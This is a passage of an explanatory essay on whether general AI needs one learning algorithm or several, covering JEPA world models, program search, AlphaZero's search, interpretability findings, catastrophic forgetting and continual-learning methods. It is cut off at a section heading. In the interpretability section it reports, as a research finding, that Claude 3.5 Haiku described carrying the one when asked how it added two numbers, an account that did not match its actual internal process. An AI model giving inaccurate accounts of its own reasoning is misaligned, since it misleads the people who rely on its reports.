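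The world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). A model that predicts the next frame of a video pixel by pixel has to guess unpredictable details, such as the position of every leaf on a tree. A JEPA instead converts each frame into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and predicts the next embedding, so it can leave out those details.

Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper LeCun co-wrote, give a simple version. An encoder turns frame t into an embedding zₜ, and a predictor estimates the next embedding from zₜ and the action. Training lowers

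loss = ‖predicted zₜ₊₁ − actual zₜ₊₁‖² + λ × spread penalty

Without the penalty, the model could reduce the first term to zero by encoding every frame as the same numbers, which would be easy to predict but useless. Researchers call this collapse. LeWorldModel avoids it by projecting the embeddings onto 1,024 random directions and penalising them if they don't form a bell curve along each one. Identical embeddings would form a single spike, so the penalty would be large.

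To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and samples many sequences of actions. The predictor estimates where each sequence would end, and the planner measures how far that is from the goal. The planner then samples new sequences similar to the best ones, and repeats. Suppose an embedding contained only a robot's position on a track, with the robot at 0 and the goal at 5. Moves of 2, 2 and 2 would end at 6, a squared error of 1, and moves of 2, 1 and 2 would end at the goal. The robot makes only the first few moves before it looks again and replans.

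LeWorldModel has 15 million parameters and trains on one graphics chip in a few hours. Its success rate at pushing a block into position was 18% higher than that of PLDM, the closest earlier JEPA, but it did worse at moving between two rooms, the simplest task. Its prediction error rose sharply when researchers made an object jump to a random place, and much less when the object changed colour. This suggests that it had learned something about how objects move.

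According to *LeWorldModel*, planning still works only over short horizons because errors accumulate as the model predicts from its own predictions. In *LeWAM*, Balestriero (2026) reports that a model that also learns to propose actions succeeded on 46.2% of long tasks, compared with 10.9% for earlier JEPA planners. At a larger scale, *V-JEPA 2* (2025) trained a model on more than a million hours of internet video and then on less than 62 hours of robot video. The model planned well enough for robot arms in two new laboratories to pick up and place objects.

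For longer plans, LeCun proposes stacking JEPAs. In a cook, the top level might plan to mix the batter, fry it and flip the crêpe, and each step would become a goal for a lower level that controls the hands. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026) also uses a JEPA for long tasks, but it combines learned abstractions with symbolic ones, whereas LeCun wants them all to be learned.

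Much of the design remains untested. The experiments support learning a world model from embeddings, but the world model is only one of the six modules. In 2022 Meta AI said researchers still had to work out how to train the critic and the configurator, which adjusts the other modules to each task. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) cites the criticism that the configurator is still underspecified, and adds that the design has no separate, lasting store for facts.

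### Chollet's case for program search

Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzles, defines intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as how efficiently a system acquires new skills. He thinks deep learning works well where small changes in the input make little difference to the output, but needs many examples. A short program can capture an exact rule from two or three examples, but finding that program is difficult.

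Chollet proposes combining deep learning, which supplies the intuition, with program search, which finds the exact rule. Suppose a programming language has 100 operations and a puzzle needs a program of ten. There are 100^10, or 10^20, possible programs, and a computer that tested a billion per second would need about 3,000 years to try them all. If a neural network could narrow each step to five likely operations, there would be only 5^10, or about 10 million, programs to test, and the search would take a hundredth of a second. The network also has to be reliable, because if its five suggestions include the right operation 90% of the time at each step, the narrowed search will include the correct program only about 35% of the time.

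Greenblatt (2024) tried something similar in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o*. He had an LLM write thousands of Python programs for each puzzle and kept those that reproduced the examples, which solved about half of a public set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents AlexNot, a 2026 program with no neural network. It searches for short programs that compress a puzzle's data, much as Solomonoff induction favours short explanations. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of processor time for each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard, better than either alone.

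That is good evidence that the two methods solve different puzzles, but weaker evidence that a general system needs both, because people chose the patterns that guide AlexNot's search and the neural system was far smaller than a leading LLM. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 after long written reasoning, and Chollet suggested that it was searching through programs described in ordinary language. If so, he was right that the puzzles call for program search, but o3 learned to do it in training, without a separate module.

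### Planning as a test

Planning is a good test of the several-algorithms view because looking ahead seems so different from recognising a pattern. AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi, has a separate procedure for each. A neural network looks at a position and estimates how promising each move is (P) and who is likely to win. A tree search then explores possible continuations, and at each position it follows the move with the highest value of

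Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Q is the average result found so far after that move, and c controls how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, 80 to move A and 20 to move B:

| Move | Q | P | Visits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52 | 0.6 | 80 | 0.52 + 0.6 × 10/81 = 0.59 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.4 | 20 | 0.45 + 0.4 × 10/21 = 0.64 |

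The search tries B next because it has explored B less than A, even though A has done better so far. When it reaches a new position, the network produces an estimate, which the search uses to update Q for every move that led there.

The search also trains the network. If the search stopped at these 100 visits, the network would learn to give A a probability of 0.8 instead of 0.6, and to predict the game's winner. A better network makes the next search more accurate, and that search gives the network better targets.

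AlphaGo Zero, the predecessor of AlphaZero, chose its moves using a neural network and a second procedure, search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues measured how much it depended on search while playing. On the Elo scale, which predicts results from the gap between two players' ratings, it rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. That gap implies that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

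However, training can transfer much of this benefit into a network. In *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on positions from 10 million games, with evaluations from the chess engine Stockfish. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people without looking ahead explicitly. It was still weaker than Stockfish, and it relied on searches that Stockfish had run beforehand to produce the training data.

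Reasoning LLMs plan in yet another way, by writing down a possible step, checking it, and trying something else if it fails. Each token they write becomes part of their input, so the text serves as working memory and they can repeat an operation as often as needed. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes an abandoned attempt to add tree search like AlphaZero's. Text has far more possible continuations than a board game, and the researchers couldn't train a model to judge unfinished answers reliably. Rewarding correct final answers worked better, raising one model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to reconsider its own steps without being programmed to.

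Written reasoning was less reliable than a dedicated planner, at least at first. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1-preview on planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks. The model solved 97.8% of the ordinary problems, compared with 62.6% for the best LLM without such reasoning. Its score fell to 52.8% when unrelated words replaced the names of the actions. It also solved only about 24% of problems that needed at least 20 steps. A conventional planning program solved every problem. Since o1-preview is an early model, these scores don't show the limits of written reasoning.

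The comparison supports part of the several-algorithms view, since looking ahead is a different task from judging a position, and systems improve when they do both. But it doesn't show that engineers must supply the procedure for looking ahead. Explicit search works best when a program has exact rules and a clear result, as in Go. LeWorldModel also uses explicit search, but with a learned simulator instead of exact rules. Without such a simulator, a learned, less orderly search can work better.

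### One training procedure, many learned mechanisms

The main reply to the several-algorithms view is that if training can produce search, perhaps it can produce the other procedures too. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, have found some direct evidence for this.

A transformer can learn a learning algorithm, for instance. Suppose its input contains two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 3 and 2 → 6, and then asks about 4. One way to answer is to fit a weight w, starting from 0, by a single step of gradient descent. With a step size of 0.2, this gives w = 0.2 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 3, so the answer is 12. The same calculation can take another form:

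0.2 × [3 × (1 × 4) + 6 × (2 × 4)] = 12

In this form, each earlier answer counts in proportion to the product of its input and the new one. A simple attention layer can compute exactly this. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, trained small transformers on such problems and found that they behaved very much like this construction. The model's weights don't change while it solves the problem. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) found in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* that the algorithm depends on the network's size. Shallow transformers resemble gradient descent, and deeper ones resemble more exact statistical methods. Both studies used small networks and simple numerical tasks, so they show that training can produce such algorithms, but not that LLMs learn from ordinary text in the same way.

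LLMs seem to do arithmetic by combining several partial methods rather than following a single clean algorithm. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that they didn't use the method children learn at school. Groups of neurons each responded to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range, and their combined output was usually the right answer. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) found something similar. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated that the sum was near 92 and another computed that it ended in 5, which together gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the one, which didn't match the process the researchers had observed.

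Both sides can cite this result. A single training procedure produced many small mechanisms that nobody designed, as the reply predicts. But a collection of heuristics isn't the general operation over variables that Marcus has in mind. It can fail on numbers unlike those in training, whereas a few lines of code add numbers of any length correctly.

The Anthropic researchers also found planning inside the network. They gave the model a first line of verse ending in "grab it". Before it began the second line, its internal activity represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". When they suppressed the representation of "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". The model had therefore chosen a rhyme before it wrote the words leading up to it. This is difficult to reconcile with LeCun's description of each token as a mere reaction, although the model was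 planning only one line of verse.

Nobody can yet list all the mechanisms in a large model. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain networks fully, because this had proved difficult. Researchers have good evidence that some distinct mechanisms exist, but they can't say how many there are or whether models lack any that general intelligence needs.

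Mixture-of-experts models are a borderline case. In these LLMs, each layer contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. This saves computation because most of the network stays idle. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) describe one with eight experts per layer in *Mixtral of Experts*. They found no obvious division of the experts by subject, and the router seemed to respond more to syntax. All the experts have the same design and are trained together on the same objective, which doesn't guarantee that they will specialise as much as their name suggests.

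*A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (Luthra, 2026) proposes a stricter kind of modularity, with separate networks for vision, sound and language, and a controller that chooses between them for each task. Engineers could then inspect individual modules, or add new ones without retraining the rest. In a small experiment, dividing an LLM's representations by subject made them more stable. This is a reason to prefer modules for transparency, but the experiment didn't test whether they make a system more intelligent.

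### Is an LLM in a harness a hybrid?

Today's AI agents usually combine an LLM with a harness, ordinary software that runs the model's code, stores its notes and checks its output. Marcus told the World Science Festival that this harness "is really symbolic AI", because it relies on loops, conditions and Python interpreters. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he also calls Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, "plainly neurosymbolic", though he thinks its symbolic code is a mess.

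The label is accurate as a description. A Python interpreter follows explicit rules, and so does Lean, the proof checker that accepted that proof. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines. But the software that trains any neural network also contains loops and conditions. If these are enough to make a system symbolic, no system has ever been purely neural, and the label doesn't explain why some systems work better than others.

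Researchers can measure what each part of a harness contributes by comparing the same model with and without it, as Silver and colleagues did with AlphaGo Zero's search. Competition mathematics offers a rougher comparison. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean so that they could be checked automatically, and a separate geometry program together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2025 the company's Gemini Deep Think solved five of six in ordinary language, with no proof checker. The problems and models differed, so this comparison can't measure what Lean contributed, but it shows that a system can reach this level without using a proof checker.

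A checker can also help a system find an answer, as well as verify a finished one. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, asks whether the model behind OpenAI's October results wrote each proof in one go for Lean to verify, or used Lean's error messages repeatedly to guide its search. Marcus says that OpenAI's report left this open, so the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean that won't transfer beyond mathematics.

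It also matters whether an engineer or the model writes the symbolic procedure. An engineer who breaks a task into steps and programs their order builds into the harness the kind of human knowledge that Marcus recommends and Sutton warns against. If the model instead writes a program for a task it has just been given, and the harness only runs it, the explicit rules come from the model. The interpreter still supplies exactness that the network lacks, as a calculator does for a person, but the network determines what to calculate.

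The two accounts also make different predictions about better models. If Marcus is right, better networks will still need explicit components for exact reasoning, and removing those components will still reduce performance. If Sutton is right, models will stop needing the instructions that engineers write for particular tasks, but general tools such as an interpreter will remain useful. Running successive models in the same harness and in a simpler one would test this.

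Memory files are harder to classify than interpreters or proof checkers. The model writes notes in ordinary language and reads them back as part of its input, so the store is explicit, but no fixed rule operates on its contents. Deleting the files would show how much an agent depends on them, but not whether written notes can replace the lasting changes that learning makes in a brain.

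## Memory and learning after training

An AI agent can keep notes from one task to the next, but its LLM's weights normally stay the same. Continual learning means gaining lasting new knowledge and skill during use without losing the old. Critics of the single-framework view often cite memory because the obvious method for continual learning, running gradient descent on new data as it arrives, works badly.

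### Catastrophic forgetting

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a network on sums involving the number 1, then on sums involving 2. It quickly lost most of what it had learned about the first set. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and a model with two weights is enough to produce it:

output = w₁ × first input + w₂ × second input

Task A is to output 1 for the input (1, 1), and task B is to output 0 for the input (1, 0). Both weights start at 0, and gradient descent adjusts them until the squared error is zero.

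| Training | Final weights | Output for A (should be 1) | Output for B (should be 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A only | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| A, then B | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| A and B together | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Training on task A raises both weights equally because both inputs are 1. In task B the second input is 0, so only w₁ changes. It falls to 0, which lowers the output for A to 0.5. The weights (0, 1) would solve both tasks, but the error on B contains no information about A, so gradient descent doesn't raise w₂ to compensate.

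Returning to old examples solves the problem. If training alternates between A and B, staying on each until its error is zero, the weights after each return to B are (0, 0.75), (0, 0.875) and (0, 0.9375). The error on A halves every round. Engineers call this rehearsal or replay. AI companies similarly mix old data with new when they update a model, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news outlet Transformer.

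LLMs also forget, and *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that the problem gets worse as models get larger. It also cites evidence that low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, can reduce forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught Qwen3 models twenty facts in sequence. Varied training examples helped the models apply a new fact to unfamiliar questions. Sometimes a model that had stopped using an earlier fact still gave the right answer a higher probability than it had before being taught that fact. Forgetting can therefore be partial even when the model no longer uses the fact, much as half of the answer to task A survives in the two-weight model.

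### Complementary learning systems

In 1953 a surgeon removed much of the hippocampus from both sides of Henry Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards Molaison could hold a conversation and recall his childhood, but he could hardly form any lasting memories of new events. He still improved with practice at manual skills, such as tracing a shape he could see only in a mirror, so he had lost only some kinds of learning.

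James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly offered an explanation in 1995, which psychologists call complementary learning systems theory. The hippocampus stores individual experiences quickly, while the cortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays stored experiences, so the cortex can learn from them gradually, mixed with others. Their argument that one system can't do both jobs has five premises:

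1. To generalise, a learner needs representations that overlap. What it learns about robins should partly apply to canaries, so both must use some of the same connections.
2. When representations overlap, a large change for one item disturbs the others.
3. A system that generalises must therefore change its connections a little at a time, while it keeps meeting a mixture of examples.
4. An animal must also remember some events after a single experience, such as where it met a predator.
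5. Storing an event at once without disturbing others requires representations that barely overlap, and these are poor for generalising.

A simple calculation illustrates the conflict over speed. Suppose an animal finds food at a certain tree on 70% of its visits, and updates its estimate by

new estimate = old estimate + a × (outcome − old estimate)

The outcome is 1 for food and 0 for none. If a is 1, the estimate always equals the latest outcome. If a is 0.05, the estimate is typically within about 0.07 of the true 0.7, but one visit barely changes it. No single value of a gives both the latest outcome and the long-run average, but two copies of the rule with different values of a do.

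The third premise was too general. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats to find different flavours of food in different places. Once the rats knew the layout, they could learn a new flavour and its place in one trial, and two days later they no longer needed the hippocampus to remember it. McClelland later showed that the kind of network he had used in 1995 can also learn quickly when new information fits what it has already learned. The cortex therefore needs slow learning mainly for information that conflicts with existing knowledge.

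The theory explains why one learning speed and one kind of representation are not enough. It doesn't require the hippocampus and cortex to follow different learning rules.

### A claimed proof against optimisation

In *Optimisation Is Not What You Need*, Ibias (2025) presents a proof that any method that adjusts weights to lower a loss will suffer catastrophic forgetting when it trains on a new problem. He concludes that AGI needs something other than optimisation.

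The proof starts with a theorem that two sets of weights that solve different problems can give the same outputs on both sets of training data only if the weights are identical. Ibias then reasons that learning a new problem must change the weights. According to the theorem, the outputs on the old problem could stay the same only if the weights did too, so the old outputs must change.

The theorem's proof assumes that weights which solve different problems give different outputs on every input. This is false in the two-weight model, where the weights (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) both give 1 for the input (1, 1). The later step also misapplies the theorem by using it for outputs that agree only on the old data, when it covers outputs that agree on both the old and the new data.

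Ordinary gradient descent can also produce a counterexample to the final result. Suppose the model has learned task A, which is to give 1 for the input (1, 1), and has weights (0.5, 0.5). The new task is to give 2 for the input (1, −1), for which the model currently gives 0. Training raises w₁ and lowers w₂ by the same amount until the weights are (1.5, −0.5). The model now gives 2 for the new input and still gives 1 for the old one. The claimed theorem is therefore false, because the model has changed its weights and learned a different problem without forgetting the first.

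Even a valid proof would have shown less than the title suggests, because Ibias counts any change in an old output as catastrophic forgetting. A change from 1 to 0.999 would qualify, and so would an improvement. He also infers that a single huge network can't solve many different tasks. That wouldn't follow even from a true theorem, because a network can train on the tasks together, as LLMs do.

Ibias allows some exceptions. A lookup table doesn't forget, because adding an entry doesn't change the others, and a group of networks can avoid forgetting if each has only one task. He also tests Unsupervised Cognition, a method that builds representations of its inputs instead of adjusting weights. It scored 95.32% on a breast cancer dataset, learned a diabetes dataset with 69.70% accuracy, and then scored 95.32% on the first dataset again. The reverse order gave the same scores. Ibias acknowledges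 that the test is limited. The method built separate representations for the two problems, so the test shows that it can keep memories apart, but not that it can share knowledge between tasks without interference, which is the difficult part of the problem. His other suggested alternative, the JEPA, learns by lowering a loss.

### Imitating a learner

Byrnes argues more narrowly that imitating a learner does not reproduce its learning. Suppose a transformer is trained on a record of a program like DQN learning an Atari game, from its first random moves through a million rounds of practice, and then plays the game with its weights frozen. Byrnes expects it to reproduce the kind of play in the record, but not to keep improving for millions more moves and find strategies that never appeared there, as the original program could.

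The original program improves by changing its weights, and each change builds on earlier ones. The transformer would have to reproduce the effect of all those changes in its temporary internal activity, while its own weights stayed fixed. Solomonoff's ideal predictor could do this because the program's learning algorithm is one of the programs in its mixture, but a real transformer can perform only the calculations that fit in its layers.

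Byrnes limits his argument to imitation with frozen weights. He accepts that a transformer can imitate a few steps of learning, since in-context learning can carry out some steps of gradient descent. The argument doesn't cover everything that reinforcement learning might add. It also doesn't cover a system that regularly retrains on experience it collects, because the learning would then come from the retraining. He doesn't claim that the argument rules out superintelligent LLMs.

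The main reply is that LLMs can reason in writing. A network with 100 layers performs at most about 100 steps in a row for each token, but over 100,000 written tokens it can perform up to 10 million. It could also record new concepts in the text for later use.

Byrnes answers that the model must interpret its notes with the same weights every time, so notes about ideas it doesn't understand won't help. He imagines an LLM trained on text without any linear algebra, the mathematics of vectors and matrices, and then given textbooks on it. He predicts it would fail at hard questions, because each concept depends on others it has never learned. Critics think the model could write explanations suited to itself, and that reinforcement learning could make it better at this. The dispute is about how much new understanding a model can store as text, which the linear algebra experiment would test directly.

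Byrnes also proposes a less demanding test. Researchers could end the record while the original program is still improving, then check whether the imitator goes on to beat the best play in the record. If it kept improving as the original would, that would undermine his argument. It would prove little if the imitator only learned to play well faster than the original did, because it could have copied the finished strategy.

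### Keeping a network able to learn

*What are the real problems of continual learning?* defines continual learning as a system's ability to keep improving for as long as it exists, and argues that the field has focused on the wrong problems. A network that remembered every old task would still fail by this definition if it could no longer learn new ones.

A neural network trained on one task after another can become worse at learning new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) tested for this in three settings in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. The main one used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. A network learned to tell one pair of categories apart, such as cats and houses, then moved on to another pair, for thousands of pairs. Each task had 1,200 training images and 200 test images. Accuracy reached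 88% on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task the network performed little better than a linear model with no hidden layers, and sometimes worse. The tasks had not become harder, so accuracy fell because the network had become worse at learning.

Their remedy, continual backpropagation, adds one procedure to ordinary training:

1. It scores each hidden unit by multiplying the size of its output by the total size of its outgoing weights, and keeps a running average.
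2. Every so often, it resets the unit with the lowest score. The unit gets new random incoming weights, and its outgoing weights become 0 so that it doesn't disturb what the network already does.
3. It protects new units from another reset until they have had time to become useful.

Resets are rare. In a layer of 512 units with a replacement rate of 0.00001, one reset happens about every 200 updates.

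On the ImageNet tasks, continual backpropagation kept the network able to learn and outperformed the other methods. In another experiment, a network learned 100 image categories, five at a time, while still training on the old ones. With standard training, its final accuracy was 5% lower than that of a network trained from scratch on all 100. Continual backpropagation eliminated this gap and reached 76.13% accuracy.

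The third setting was a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. With standard training, it improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it was failing every time. With continual backpropagation and a slight penalty on large weights, it was still improving at 50 million steps.

Dohare and colleagues conclude that lasting learning needs a random component in addition to gradient descent. Their results only partly support this. On the ImageNet tasks, a penalty on large weights, which is just another term in the objective, also kept the network learning for at least 5,000 tasks. It worked less well than random resets, particularly for the robot. The experiments show that resets help, but not that every network needs them. The researchers used small networks because repeating such experiments with LLMs would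 have cost too much, and they didn't test whether resets prevent forgetting.

### Memory as optimisation at several speeds

Google researchers have tried to build the two speeds of complementary learning systems into a model's architecture. *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025) combines attention, which handles recent text, with a long-term memory, which is a small neural network whose weights change while the model is in use.

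The model turns each piece of input into a key, which works like a label, and a value, which is the content to store. The memory learns to produce the value when it receives the key. Its loss is the squared difference between its output and the right value, and it updates by

S ← η × previous S − θ × slope of the loss

memory ← memory + S

The slope is steep when the memory gives a poor answer, so unexpected inputs change the memory most. Behrouz and colleagues call this slope surprise, whereas Friston uses the word to mean improbability. θ sets how strongly the current input counts, and η sets how much of the previous update carries over. The model adjusts both to the input. A decay term lets old contents fade so that the memory doesn't fill up.

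Suppose the memory is a single number m that starts at 0, and the right value is 1. The loss is (m − 1)², θ is 0.25 and η is 0.5. The first slope is −2, so S is 0.5 and m becomes 0.5. If the same input appears again, the slope is −1 and S is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.5, which takes m to 1. Without the carry-over, m would reach only 0.75.

In earlier, ordinary training, the model learns how to form keys and values and how to set η and θ, so one optimisation process trains a system that contains another.

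Behrouz and colleagues report that Titans did better than transformers with the same context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. The BABILong benchmark requires a model to combine facts scattered through a long text. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay on this research, reports that a fine-tuned version of Titans stayed above 90% accuracy on BABILong at one million tokens, and that the largest Titans model had only 760 million parameters.

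These results support Titans as a way of handling long texts, which is different from acquiring new skills. *Titans Revisited* (2025) rebuilt the system and confirmed that the memory helped when the model had to process its input in chunks. But it also found that updating the memory alone, with the rest of the model frozen, did not produce meaningful learning during use.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) generalises the idea by treating a model and its training as a set of optimisation problems, one inside another, each updating at its own speed. In this account, a transformer has only the two extremes of speed. Attention adapts to every token but keeps nothing once the text is gone, while the weights in the other layers never change after training. The paper's model, Hope, adds speeds in between, using a chain of blocks that update at different intervals. Fast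 blocks adapt to recent input, and slow ones hold knowledge for longer and can help restore what the fast ones lose.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a test in which a model learned to translate two languages, first Manchu and then Kalamang, from material in its input. With standard in-context learning, learning the second language caused severe forgetting of the first. Adding blocks with different speeds reduced the forgetting with each added level, and with three levels the model nearly matched its score from learning one language alone. Because the comparison varied the number of levels, it is useful evidence that the range of speeds matters. Hope also stayed above 90% on BABILong at 10 million tokens after fine-tuning.

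Brain waves inspired the design, but the parallel is loose because brain waves reflect how often groups of neurons are active together, whereas Hope's intervals set how often weights change. Behrouz and colleagues also leave out replay, which they consider at least as important as the stage of memory formation they model. In complementary learning systems theory, replay protects old knowledge, so Hope tests only part of the theory.

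Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told the publication Transformer that the work isn't a breakthrough and probably just makes models "forget a little bit less". He pointed out that people still prepare the data, whereas a person has to work out what to learn from unsorted experience. The largest version of Hope trained from scratch had 1.3 billion parameters, so its results don't show how the method would perform in a leading LLM.

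### Notes, long contexts and new releases

Other researchers and writers think that AI can do without lasting weight changes during use. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that a model can instead write files when it finishes a task, with short memories that it will always see and longer documents that it can look up. Every few months, the developer releases a better model, which inherits the files.

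The essay estimates how long this could last. Suppose a context window holds a million tokens and the work itself needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of memories for each, it fills the other half in 50 days. A new model could then compress the memories or move details into the documents. Developers could train this skill with reinforcement learning by rewarding a model when its notes help a later copy do better and penalising long notes. The essay argues that people need to change their long-term memory partly because they can keep so little in mind at once, a limit that LLMs don't share.

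*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating an LLM, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. Its results support giving models notes for some purposes. In a simulated email program where each step depended on earlier ones, a larger Qwen model completed 46.5% of three-step tasks with notes containing advice from past attempts, and 32.4% without them.

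Notes did worse when the subject changed. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, raised accuracy on financial questions by almost 40%, but almost all of that gain disappeared after it rewrote the instructions for biology. New instructions can therefore damage old abilities even though the weights stay the same.

No method that changed weights was best at everything either. One method, SDFT, trains a model on new data while keeping its answers close to those of its previous version. It was the only method that finished a sequence of three subjects with every score at or above its starting level. But when some facts in Wikipedia had changed, its score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, handled the changed facts better but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where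 the reward was noisy. These rankings might differ for larger models or models that reason in writing.

AI companies mostly give their models new information through stored notes and new releases. The publication Transformer reported in early 2026 that leading models still had frozen weights after release. A chatbot that seems to remember a user is looking up information in a separate database. Business customers can adapt some models with LoRA, but this requires a separate round of training and doesn't let the model learn from each conversation. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, had predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution to continual learning, but *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* still treated it as an open problem in July.

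Companies also have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. A provider can serve many users efficiently because they share one set of weights, and it would lose much of that efficiency if every user had a different set. If a model kept learning from its users, they could also teach it to behave badly. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of learning after release is that the model loses its certification, since safety reviews and other tests apply to one exact version of the weights. The lack of continual learning in these products is therefore weak evidence that it is technically impossible.

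### One algorithm or several?

It is reasonable to count two learners as one algorithm if they differ only in speed. The two copies of the rule for estimating food differ in a single number, and the blocks in Hope differ mainly in how often they update. Byrnes applies the same standard to the cortex, treating differences between its areas as variations in settings.

But changing the learning speed alone doesn't prevent forgetting. In the two-weight model, a smaller step size only delays it. Training on task B halves w₁ in about 7 updates with a step size of 0.05, and in about 69 with 0.005. With enough training on B, both step sizes lead to the same weights. Replay prevents forgetting because it brings the error on task A back into training. For that, a system needs a way to store or regenerate old examples and a rule for choosing which to repeat. These are additions to gradient descent,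 not changes to its speed. Continual backpropagation also adds a procedure, which finds the least useful units and replaces them with randomly initialised ones.

The evidence on memory therefore supports a moderate form of the several-algorithms view, in which gradient descent works alongside procedures for storing, selecting and replacing information. These procedures don't necessarily need separate objectives, since replay in the two-weight model lowers the same squared error over more examples. Designers may not have to write every procedure by hand, because training already sets what Titans stores and how quickly it fades.

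## Whether different models and abilities share a common factor

Memory seems to need several procedures, but two other lines of evidence suggest that AI progress has a more unified basis. Models trained separately on different kinds of data come to represent the world in similar ways, and models that do well on one test tend to do well on very different tests. A single underlying process could produce either pattern, but so could other causes.

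### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

A neural network turns each input into an embedding, and inputs that it treats as similar have similar embeddings. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that as networks improve, their embeddings converge on a shared statistical model of reality, regardless of their training data or objective. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of the real world. In this analogy, images and text are the shadows, and better networks infer more about the world that produced them.

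Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why networks converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks reduces the ways networks can differ. Larger networks can represent more possible solutions, which makes them more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which narrows the range of likely solutions further.

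Researchers can compare two networks by checking which items' embeddings are close together in each. They can't compare the embeddings number by number, because each network arranges its numbers differently. Suppose researchers give an image model photographs of a dog, a wolf, a cat, a bus and a bicycle, and give a language model a caption for each photograph. The dog's two nearest neighbours are the wolf and the cat in the image model, and the cat and the bicycle in the language model. The models share one of the two neighbours, so the dog's score is 0.5. The alignment between the models is the average score over all the items.

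The original benchmark has 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia and compares the ten nearest neighbours that two models give each item, so unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues found that language models that predicted text better aligned better with image models. Among 78 image models, the most capable were the most alike.

Some of this similarity may come from the size of the networks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that longer embeddings raise the similarity score on some measures even when the embeddings are unrelated. Deeper networks are also more likely to produce a high score by chance, because researchers usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best result. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while two 80-layer networks have 6,400.

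To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the data so that captions no longer matched images, repeated the comparison many times, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The convergence in overall structure largely disappeared. Networks still placed the same items close together, but not at the same distances.

*Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) tested 21 language models, including newer ones. On detailed captions written by people, the models' alignment with an image model correlated at 0.66 with their scores on MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects. (A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.) The link was weaker on the short, noisy Wikipedia captions. Alignment had no significant link with scores on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, although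 Huh and colleagues had seen one in earlier models. Language and image models may therefore share knowledge of what the world contains more than they share an ability to reason.

They also share only part of that knowledge. On the Wikipedia data, the best match Herbst and colleagues found between an image model and a language model scored 0.14, while two models trained on the same kind of data scored about 0.5.

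### A theorem about training pairs

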